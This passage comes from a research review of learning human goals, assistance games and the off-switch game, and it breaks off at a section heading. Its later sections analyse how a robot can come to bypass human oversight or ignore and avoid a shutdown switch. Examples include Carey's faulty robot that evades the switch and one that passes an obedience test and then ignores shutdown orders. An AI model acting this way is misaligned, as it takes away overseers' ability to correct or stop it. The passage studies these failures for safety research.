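| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62% |
| Network that learns bias and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 64% |
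| The same network without that start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes optimal behavior | 96% | 48% | 26% |

Among the networks, learning the bias gave the best results overall, mostly by avoiding the very poor results that each fixed assumption gave for people who violated it. But replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the score for the perfect planner from 87 to 98 percent, a larger gain than learning had brought for most of the people without slips. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. This holds for the people without slips, but for those with slips the exact calculation earned only about half the reward, because it assumed there would be none.

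A learner can also score well while misjudging everything except the best square. Someone with a bias often still ends up at that square, and a learner that identifies it can earn most of the reward.

Applying the method to real people would require thousands of demonstrations of tasks whose goals the designer already knows. Researchers could collect these from laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the goal. But people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a network trained on games would infer the wrong goals from people's behavior at work or at home.

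### Noticing that no available reward fits

A more modest aim is to detect when the system doesn't understand someone. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates β together with the reward. The robot takes a person's demonstrations or pushes on its arm, along with a list of features the person might care about, and computes a probability for each combination of feature weights and β. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, no weighting of the listed features explains the person's behavior well, and the robot can either stop and ask or ignore the input. The quadcopter's planner lowers β on similar evidence, but it does so to keep its distance from someone rather than to learn their goals.

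Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, β was correctly low for every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered.

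In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot while it moved. To estimate β quickly, the robot compared the force of each push with the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. A push that uses more force than needed probably has some other purpose. When people corrected something that was not on the list, a robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the behavior they wanted than one with a fixed β, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. When the feature was on the list, the two robots did equally well. Participants did not rate either robot as significantly better at understanding the task, which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't reveal what the person wanted.

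This kind of alarm works best when the robot considers few rewards. With more rewards to choose from, one is more likely to fit a person's behavior by chance, and Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may then mistake a missing feature for slight noise. A low β also doesn't show whether a person is being careless about a goal the robot considers or carefully pursuing one it doesn't.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with part of this problem by giving each feature its own β. The person's behavior depends on the product of a feature's β and its weight, so a weight of 2 with a β of 0.1 looks the same as a weight of 0.2 with a β of 1, even though the first person cares a great deal about the laptop and was busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which of them it is unsure about,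 and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions improved the learned rewards more than random questions or collecting more data did.

### Testing people instead of watching them

Besides asking people questions, a system can get evidence that passive observation can't supply by changing what happens to them and seeing how they react. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a system that sees someone's choices but not the results. Suppose two headache remedies work 80 and 60 percent of the time, and the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. The remedies then seem to them to work 90 and 80 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this person's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of someone who judges accurately and whose remedies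 really do work 90 and 80 percent of the time. A system that sees only the choices can therefore only guess which person it is watching, however long it watches.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose because it depends on what the person already believes. In the paper's model, the more confident someone is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes, so a person with this bias can stay with the worse option forever. If the system makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, but a person with confirmation bias will probably keep choosing it. A long enough run of failures distinguishes the two as reliably as the designer likes, provided the person was confident enough at the start. The test cannot distinguish unbiased people from those who sometimes overlook successes but never mistake a failure for a success, because both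 groups see the failures correctly.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume the machine already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, including a rigged one. The test works because Biechy and colleagues give the system two fully specified types of person to choose between. The test also requires deliberately making something fail for a user, which would be hard to justify with real headache remedies.

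### Why better prediction need not reveal goals

A prediction of someone's actions depends on both the human model and the inferred reward, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. A machine that acts for the person combines the inferred reward with its own planning instead of the human model, so nothing cancels the error in the reward. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model in which this person wants to smoke predicts their behavior very well, but a machine acting on that model would keep buying them cigarettes.

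In an extreme case from experiments by Shah and colleagues, the network that learned bias and rewards together without starting near optimal predicted actions better than any other method in the table, with 72 percent accuracy even on maps with new walls. Yet a perfect planner pursuing its inferred rewards earned only 3 percent of the available reward. The exact calculation predicted only 26 percent of actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, but its inferred rewards earned the same planner 98 percent.

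*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method assumes that people look ahead without limit. The paper's method combines several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and it changes the mixture with the situation.

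| Method | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Reward learning with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modeling foresight greatly improved the predictions but left the inferred reward largely unchanged. The standard and new rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. This could mean that the standard reward was already about right, or that both methods share an error. Prediction scores can't show which is true, and the most accurate predictor in both tasks had no reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first estimates behavior, then recovers a reward from it in a separate step.

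The same limit applies to language models as predictors of human choice. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan reports making only a little progress on human models after working on them for a long time, and hopes that large models' understanding of human behavior will help. A language model that predicted every choice a person would make could imitate that person very well, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts with a machine that already makes such predictions, so accuracy alone can't overcome the limit.

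Language models could instead supply the missing assumptions, since people write a great deal about what others want and the mistakes they make. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify which features people are likely to care about in a task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones. Assumptions from this source would reflect the disagreements among the people who wrote the text. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

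## Assistance games when the human does not play the assumed strategy

Most of the learners described so far observe people who behave as though no one were learning from them. But someone who knows that a robot is trying to work out their goal can help it, for example by doing the task in a way that rules out other goals. Assistance games allow for this, which makes the robot more useful to people who communicate as it expects. It also adds a way for the robot's human model to be wrong, because the robot may see a message in an action that the person didn't intend as one.

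### The game and its two kinds of solution

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as follows. Chance picks a starting state and a goal θ from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the goal. At each step t, both players observe the state s_t, the human takes an action h_t, the robot takes an action m_t, and both receive the same reward, R(s_t, h_t, m_t; θ). Each also sees what the other did. If the human follows policy π_H and the robot follows π_R, their expected total is

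J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, h_t, m_t; θ)]

where the average covers the possible goals as well as chance events.

An optimal pair is a human policy and a robot policy that together maximize J. A best response is a robot policy that maximizes J for one fixed human policy. To play an optimal pair, the two players would have to agree in advance on what each action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human policy in that pair.

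Even if a robot responds optimally to a sensible human policy, the two policies may not be optimal as a pair. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they preferred, and the robot's best response to that person is ordinary IRL.

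Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they earn 1.02 points, but the robot then infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, they earn 0.02 points less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. A person who understands the robot therefore has a reason to violate its assumption about them, and in this case doing so earns more points overall.

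Once the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response is a planning problem for a single agent, because the person can be treated as part of the environment and the goal as a hidden part of its state. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning with incomplete information. After every human action, the robot updates its probability for each goal, just as a reward learner does, with π_H as the human model. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward, which may include actions that reveal more about the goal. The robot therefore uses the human model both to interpret the person's last action and to predict their next ones. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant on this single-agent version of the problem.

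To find an optimal pair of policies, a planner has to choose the human's policy as well as the robot's. At each step it must consider every rule that assigns an action to each goal, and with four actions and four goals there are 256 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search by calculating how a person who anticipated the robot's plan would act. The method also works for people who make Boltzmann-style errors, but the robot's policy is optimal only for the kind of person it assumes.

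The robot's policy is optimal here if no other policy would get more reward on average, provided the person follows π_H. The off-switch game, which models whether a robot will let a person switch it off, has the same kind of condition on the person's behavior.

If the person acts once and the robot responds once, a wrong π_H can do only limited damage. Let δ be the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong actions, averaged over goals, and let W be the gap between the largest and smallest possible rewards. The error changes the expected reward of any robot policy by at most δW, so the best response to the model is at most 2δW worse than the best response to the real person. Someone who departs from the model 1 time in 100 therefore lowers the expected reward by at most 2 percent of W. This bound is more reassuring than the theorems about inferring rewards, because here the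 robot knows how likely each goal is and only has to do well on average in the game it planned for. But errors can add up over many steps, and the difference between acting and teaching is often large.

### Literal and pedagogic people

A literal person acts well for their own goal, apart from random slips. A pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the robot, even when other actions would serve the goal more directly. In a cooking game from Malik and colleagues, a person and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both recipes need bread and meat. The robot starts by adding meat. A literal person who wants a sandwich may then add bread, which leaves the robot unsure which recipe they want. Under the optimal pair of strategies for the person and robot, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. A robot that expects this will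 make a sandwich for anyone who hesitates at the start, even if they want soup.

A smaller example shows the harm a wrong assumption can do. A person has one of two equally likely goals, G1 or G2, and can take action a1 or a2. Action a1 is worth 1 point under both goals, while a2 is worth 0 under G1 and 0.8 under G2. A person who acts to teach the robot their goal takes a1 for G1 and gives up 0.2 points to take a2 for G2. A robot that expects this teaching therefore concludes from a1 that the goal is G1.

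A literal person with goal G2 and β = 5 takes a1 with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73 percent. With goal G1, they take it 99.3 percent of the time. After seeing a1, a robot that assumes the person is literal therefore gives G1 a probability of only 0.993/(0.993 + 0.731), or 58 percent.

Suppose the robot can help with G1, help with G2 or wait. Helping with the right goal adds 1 point, helping with the wrong one subtracts 2, and waiting adds nothing. After a1, the robot that expects teaching helps with G1, while the robot that expects literal behavior waits. After a2, both help with G2. The table gives the average total for the person and robot together.

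| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects literal behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| Literal person | 0.86 | 1.10 |

A literal person would earn 0.97 points alone, so a robot that expects them to teach is worse than no robot. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that a robot's help can also be worse than none when the robot ignores that the person is still learning. The damage grows with the penalty for helping with the wrong goal. If that penalty were 20 points instead of 2, a literal person and a robot that expects teaching would average −5.8 points. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that in a related game, strategies that treat human actions purely as messages can do arbitrarily badly if the person's code differs from the robot's.

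### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four totals come in the same order in every game where human and robot share a reward. Let H₀ be the literal person, H₁ the pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the best responses to each. If U is the average total, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because, by definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does. So treating a literal person as pedagogic is never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal.

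This ordering guarantees that the robot expecting literal behavior has the better worst case, but the robot expecting teaching may do better on average, so the ordering alone does not determine which one to build. In the example, the robot expecting literal behavior loses 0.50 points when the person teaches, and the robot expecting teaching loses 0.23 when the person is literal. The robot expecting teaching earns more on average if at least about a third of people teach.

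Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on walks that 60 people had taken across grids in an earlier experiment. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colors was either safe or subtracted 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. The others knew that another person would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that learner's points as a bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles.

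As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who acted literally than the robot that expected literal behavior did with people who were trying to teach. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected literal behavior guessed the reward correctly slightly more often than the robot that expected teaching, although this difference was not significant. The robot that expected teaching did better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from that model.

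One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation of this mixture, the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90 percent accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, however, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

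A robot could treat the person's style, literal or pedagogic, as another unknown. If half of all people teach, a robot in the G1–G2 example would give G1 a probability of 73 percent after seeing a1. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly estimates a person's cognitive limits while helping. But a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models did not improve the guesses of Milli and Dragan's robot, although it predicted people's walks far better than either model alone.

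They also construct a case in which the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring goals. It assigns nine observed actions four times the probability that a rival model does, but gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the rival. The rival does better because its error offsets an error in the robot's starting odds, which are even between two goals although six of the nine actions come from people with the second goal. With the right starting odds, the better predictor would also reach 0.148.

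How people behave may matter more than what the robot assumes about their behavior. Malik and colleagues simulated their cooking game with four recipes, pairing four kinds of people with robots trained on each kind. The table shows how often each pairing made the right recipe, where "slips" are Boltzmann-style errors.

| Actual person | Robot expects teaching, no slips | Robot expects teaching, slips | Robot expects literal, no slips | Robot expects literal, slips |
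|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no slips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, slips | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no slips | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, slips | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Changing the robot's model usually made little difference, while replacing a literal person with a pedagogic one raised the success rate with every robot. These results fit Milli and Dragan's suggestion to build robots that are easier to teach.

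Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people. Ten preferred the robot designed on the assumption that people would teach it, but that robot was clearly more successful only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. The researchers had told participants which robot this was, so the study does not show what people would do unprompted. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots.

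### A case for expecting teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a robot gives people more control if it expects them to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

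A literal person who makes no mistakes always starts at the side if they want A. If they want B, they start at the side or on top with equal probability. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of b. After seeing a block at the side, a robot that expects literal behavior raises this to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot adds a block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes B. As long as b is below one third, someone who wants A can't get it, whatever they do. Assuming that the person is more rational would not help, because the calculation already assumes they make no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling and describe the robot as incorrigible.

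They remove the limit with one round of reasoning about teaching. A person who wants B and expects a slightly noisy, literal-minded robot does best by starting on top, because only B allows that move. Starting at the side then becomes a signal for A. A robot that expects this signal completes A after the person places a block at the side, however unlikely A seemed at first.

The theorem covers action-separable games. In these games, a pedagogic person has at least one best action for each goal, and no such action is best for two goals. Signaling with these actions must also lose no points, so that the team can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Under these conditions, one round of reasoning produces an optimal pair for the whole game, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. A fast algorithm checks whether a game qualifies. The G1–G2 example does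 not qualify, because signaling G2 loses 0.2 points.

The algorithm can't check whether the person will teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only through calculations on the block example, without human participants. They didn't pair their robot with a literal person, but the result is easy to calculate. Suppose 20 percent of people want A, the rest want B, the robot knows this, and everyone is literal. A robot that expects teaching builds the right shape for everyone who wants A but for only half of those who want B, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. A robot that expects literal behavior builds B for everyone and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

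The robot designed for users who teach it is less accurate with people who act literally, but anyone who learns its code can get either shape. This is a good reason to choose it for people who will use it often enough to learn the code. The robot designed for literal behavior is right more often with first-time users, but no one can get A, the less common shape, from it.

### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

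Instead of starting with a model of the person, an assistant can learn from experience what each human action means. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game with T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both observe the reward. Their 63 percent guarantee limits the regret

(1 − 1/e) · max Σ_t r_t(π_H, π_A) − Σ_t r_t

where the maximum is over fixed pairs of policies and the second sum is the reward the players earned. The regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the limit on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which human actions can announce a new policy for the assistant, the regret grows as T^(1/2), and halving the limit takes about four times as many rounds.

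The 63 percent arises because the human has a limited number of signals. With ten possible human actions, the assistant's policy can contain at most ten different responses, so the players need the ten that together best serve the goals. Finding them can take too much computation, but efficient methods can guarantee 63 percent of the best result.

The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm that rarely changes its plan. This is because the assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action, and a change of plan can make what it has learned useless. The guarantee requires much less of the assistant, which needs to know its own possible actions and see the rewards, and can use any learning method that adapts to changes quickly enough.

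Part of the result still holds if the human doesn't follow the algorithm. As long as the person doesn't react to the assistant, the assistant will eventually earn nearly as much as the best fixed way of responding to what the person did. It needs no human model for this, because it sees the reward. But the person's actions may carry little information about their goal. If the person acts the same way whatever the goal is, the assistant can't infer it from those actions, and the two may earn far less than 63 percent of what the best pair could. An assistant that sees only clicks or ratings would need a human model to turn them into rewards.

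Goals may change every round, but the guarantee requires that the players' actions not affect them. Suppose there are ten goals, the human has nine actions that serve only as signals, and the players earn 1 point whenever the assistant guesses the goal. A fixed code that leaves out the rarest goal earns an average of at least 0.9 points per round. While the players are still learning, though, the assistant would guess at least one goal no more than half the time. A goal needs its own signal to be guessed more often than that, and there are only nine signals for ten goals. An opponent who always picks the goal the assistant is least likely to guess can therefore hold the players to an average of 0.5 points per round, which is less than the guaranteed 63 percent of 0.9. The guarantee also does not cover people whose goals shift in response to an assistant, even though they are not usually trying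 to defeat it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the faster rate is possible without a code agreed in advance, and how to extend the results to long interactions with a single goal, such as building a house in Minecraft.

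## Deference and shutdown when human rationality is misjudged

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them overrule it, because their decision carries information about the goal. The strength of this reason depends on how reliable the machine thinks people are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the problem with a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

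- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is the average reward from waiting minus that of the better alternative:

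Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational person allows good actions and blocks harmful ones, so waiting for that person's decision yields U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative. Waiting therefore never does worse than acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or harmful.

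Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting for a rational person is worth 0.8. If the person instead decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8·(1 − e) − 0.2·2·e = 0.8 − 1.2e

This is more than 0.4 only if e is below 1/3, so the robot defers only if it believes the person is wrong less than a third of the time.

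### Misjudging how reliable the person is

| Actual error rate | Rate the robot believes | What the robot does | Average reward | Loss from the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Waits | 0.68 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Acts at once | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Waits | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Acts at once | 0.40 | None |

A false belief about the human's error rate causes a loss here only when the believed and actual rates fall on opposite sides of 1/3. A robot that believes the rate is 0.3 when it is really 0.01 still defers. When the rates do fall on opposite sides, the loss is 1.2 times the distance between the actual rate and 1/3. If people do at least as well as a coin flip, the robot can therefore lose up to 0.4 points by wrongly bypassing them and up to 0.2 by wrongly deferring to them.

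Overestimating a person's rationality is also easier for the robot to discover than underestimating it, because a robot that waits for the person's decisions can learn from them, but one that bypasses the person never sees the decisions that would correct its underestimate. Bypassing a person who errs 10 percent of the time also raises the chance that a harmful action goes ahead from 2 percent to 20 percent.

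The cutoff of 1/3 depends on the robot's confidence in the action. If the chance of harm were 2 percent instead of 20 percent, the robot would wait only if it believed the person erred less than about 4 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of U has no reason to wait unless the person never errs. A robot that keeps learning what people want may therefore tolerate fewer and fewer of their mistakes. This is sometimes appropriate, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

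People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the Boltzmann version of the game, the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). In the example, the robot waits if it believes that β is above about 0.53. At that value, the person blocks 37 percent of good actions and allows 26 percent of harmful ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

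Δ = σ²·β·E[π(U)·(1 − π(U))] − |μ|·P(C)

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if the switch worked at random, as though lightning had struck it. The other term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on U. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears at β = 0.

A designer could try to offset a robot's low estimate of human rationality by exaggerating its doubts about its own actions. If the robot in the example believed that the chance of harm was 40 percent, it would wait even for someone it thought erred 40 percent of the time. But if it thought the person erred 50 percent of the time, it would switch itself off and give up the 0.4 points it could earn by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that exaggerated uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when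 it had many actions to choose from.

People can also make one kind of error more often than the other, such as blocking good actions more often than they allow harmful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human errors, its choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action and of a harmful one, and how often the person decides correctly about each. In the example, if the person blocks a fraction x of good actions and allows a fraction y of harmful ones, the robot waits only if 2x + y < 1.

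This rule favors lax supervisors over cautious ones. The robot bypasses a supervisor who stops every harmful action but also blocks 60 percent of good ones, because waiting for that person's decision is worth only 0.32. It defers to one who approves every good action and 90 percent of harmful ones, since waiting is then worth 0.44. These choices are best if the robot's probabilities are right, but if it underestimates the danger, it bypasses the person most likely to prevent the harm.

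### A prior that leaves out the true reward

The robot can also refuse to defer because its prior over rewards excludes the true one, even if its model of the person's reliability is accurate. Suppose it believes that the action is worth either +1 or +3, but the action is actually worth −2. Under the robot's beliefs, waiting can only lose reward, so it acts at once even if it considers the person 99.9 percent reliable. If it did wait and the person pressed the switch, it could only interpret the press as a mistake.

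In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) builds examples of this failure. A person recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. A safe route earns 1 point. A risky one earns 2 points if a number θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows the true one. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot treat the loss of 50 points as a gain of 54.

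The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the person recommends, because it expects either 2 or 54 points, both more than 1. Learning the correct θ from the person doesn't help, because finding out that θ is 1 makes the risky route look even better. The disaster happens in 5 percent of all cases and lowers the average total by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the average total is negative whatever the person does.

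Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky route and tries several ways of making it work.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced obedience, but a path avoids the switch | Takes that path | Negative |
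| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the fault | 0 |
| As above, with shutdown worth as much as continuing, and a small cost for avoiding the switch | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, with a small gain for avoiding the switch | Avoids it | Negative |

The last two designs use a version of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate a machine for shutting down so that it has no reason to resist. Whether the compensation works here depends on a trivial loss or gain, such as the robot being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

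The examples show that a robot can lose its incentive to defer when its designers have made a serious mistake, which is the situation an off switch is meant for. This is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues for a small, separately verified program that can force a shutdown even if the rest of the system has errors, together with a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid that program.

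### Missing features and disobedience

A designer who leaves out something people care about excludes the true reward, even without making a sign error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round. The robot uses all the orders so far to infer how much the person values each feature of the available actions, then takes the action that scores best.

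If its model is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. It can do better only by disobeying. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

A robot that uses maximum likelihood chooses the feature weights that make people's orders most probable. It behaves the same whatever β, or level of human rationality, it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales the weights. A robot that also has a prior over the weights performs best when its model is correct, but it is more sensitive to a wrong β. If it assumes that people are more careless than they are, their orders barely change its prior, and it may overrule them.

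Missing features are harmful even with maximum likelihood estimation. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with too few features disobeyed more than they should have and could earn less than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than robots with the correct set, and still eventually gained the full advantage of acting on their own judgment. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. More orders don't make up for a missing feature. Hadfield-Menell writes in a later thesis that the robot will indefinitely have a positive probability of taking worse actions than it could.

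The robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. Suppose three hotels cost $50, $100 and $150 and are 1, 2 and 3 kilometers away. The $100 hotel is exactly midway between the others on both features, so no weights on price and distance make it the single best choice. If someone orders it because it is quiet, a robot that knows only price and distance can't explain the order.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test based on a property of maximum likelihood. After a single order, a robot using this method follows the order if any weights at all make it the best choice. The test has three steps:

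1. The robot follows every order during a trial period.
2. For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If the calculated action matches the order nearly every time, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise, it remains obedient.

With a trial of ten orders, this robot outperformed an unchecked one when features were missing and matched it when none were.

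Carey describes a fault that the test can't detect. Suppose the robot's model of the world doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and the robot always performs the bad one. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot appears to predict every order perfectly. It passes the test and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores orders to shut down.

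### A rational person who lacks information

Even a perfectly rational person can decide badly if the machine knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

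| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. This policy is always wrong for legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which earns 1.75 points. For the assistant, the user's ignorance has the same effect as a high error rate.

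If the human knows everything the AI knows, an optimal pair of policies exists in which the AI always defers, while an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant waits for approval of both types of code. When the user sees the full number, the assistant runs one type without asking, and the average reward rises from 1 to about 1.33.

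This happens partly because a user who knows that the assistant waits only for one type of code can infer from its waiting which type it has. But Garber and colleagues find that better information can reduce deference even if the user doesn't make this inference. With such a user, better information can also lower the average reward, which could give the assistant a reason to keep the user less informed. Letting the assistant send a limited number of messages can also reduce deference, but always deferring becomes optimal again if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed.

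### Other sources of information and other decision rules

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about U only by waiting for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch and use that source to decide for itself. Suppose the source let it judge the action in the running example with an error rate of 0.05. Bypassing the person would then be worth 0.74, while waiting for someone with an error rate of 0.1 would be worth 0.68. The robot would bypass the person even though it had judged their reliability correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source among the conditions for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

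Waiting to ask the person also helps only if the interruption does them little or no harm. At an error rate of 0.1, the benefit disappears if the person loses more than 0.28 points by being interrupted.

Whether the robot defers also depends on its decision rule. Suppose it thinks the person's error rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A robot that maximizes expected reward values waiting at 0.5 and defers. A robot that judges each choice by its lowest average reward over the two error rates values waiting at 0.32 and acting at 0.4, so its caution about the person's reliability leads it to bypass them. If it also judged the action by its worst outcome, it would switch itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes expected utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning in its argument for uncertainty and deference, so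 the argument does not cover other decision rules.

The same paper argues that shutdown commands need strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. *The Veto Variable* describes a different proposal, from Thornley, for an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. Such an agent could accept shutdown without being uncertain about its goal.

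### Deference without a model of the person

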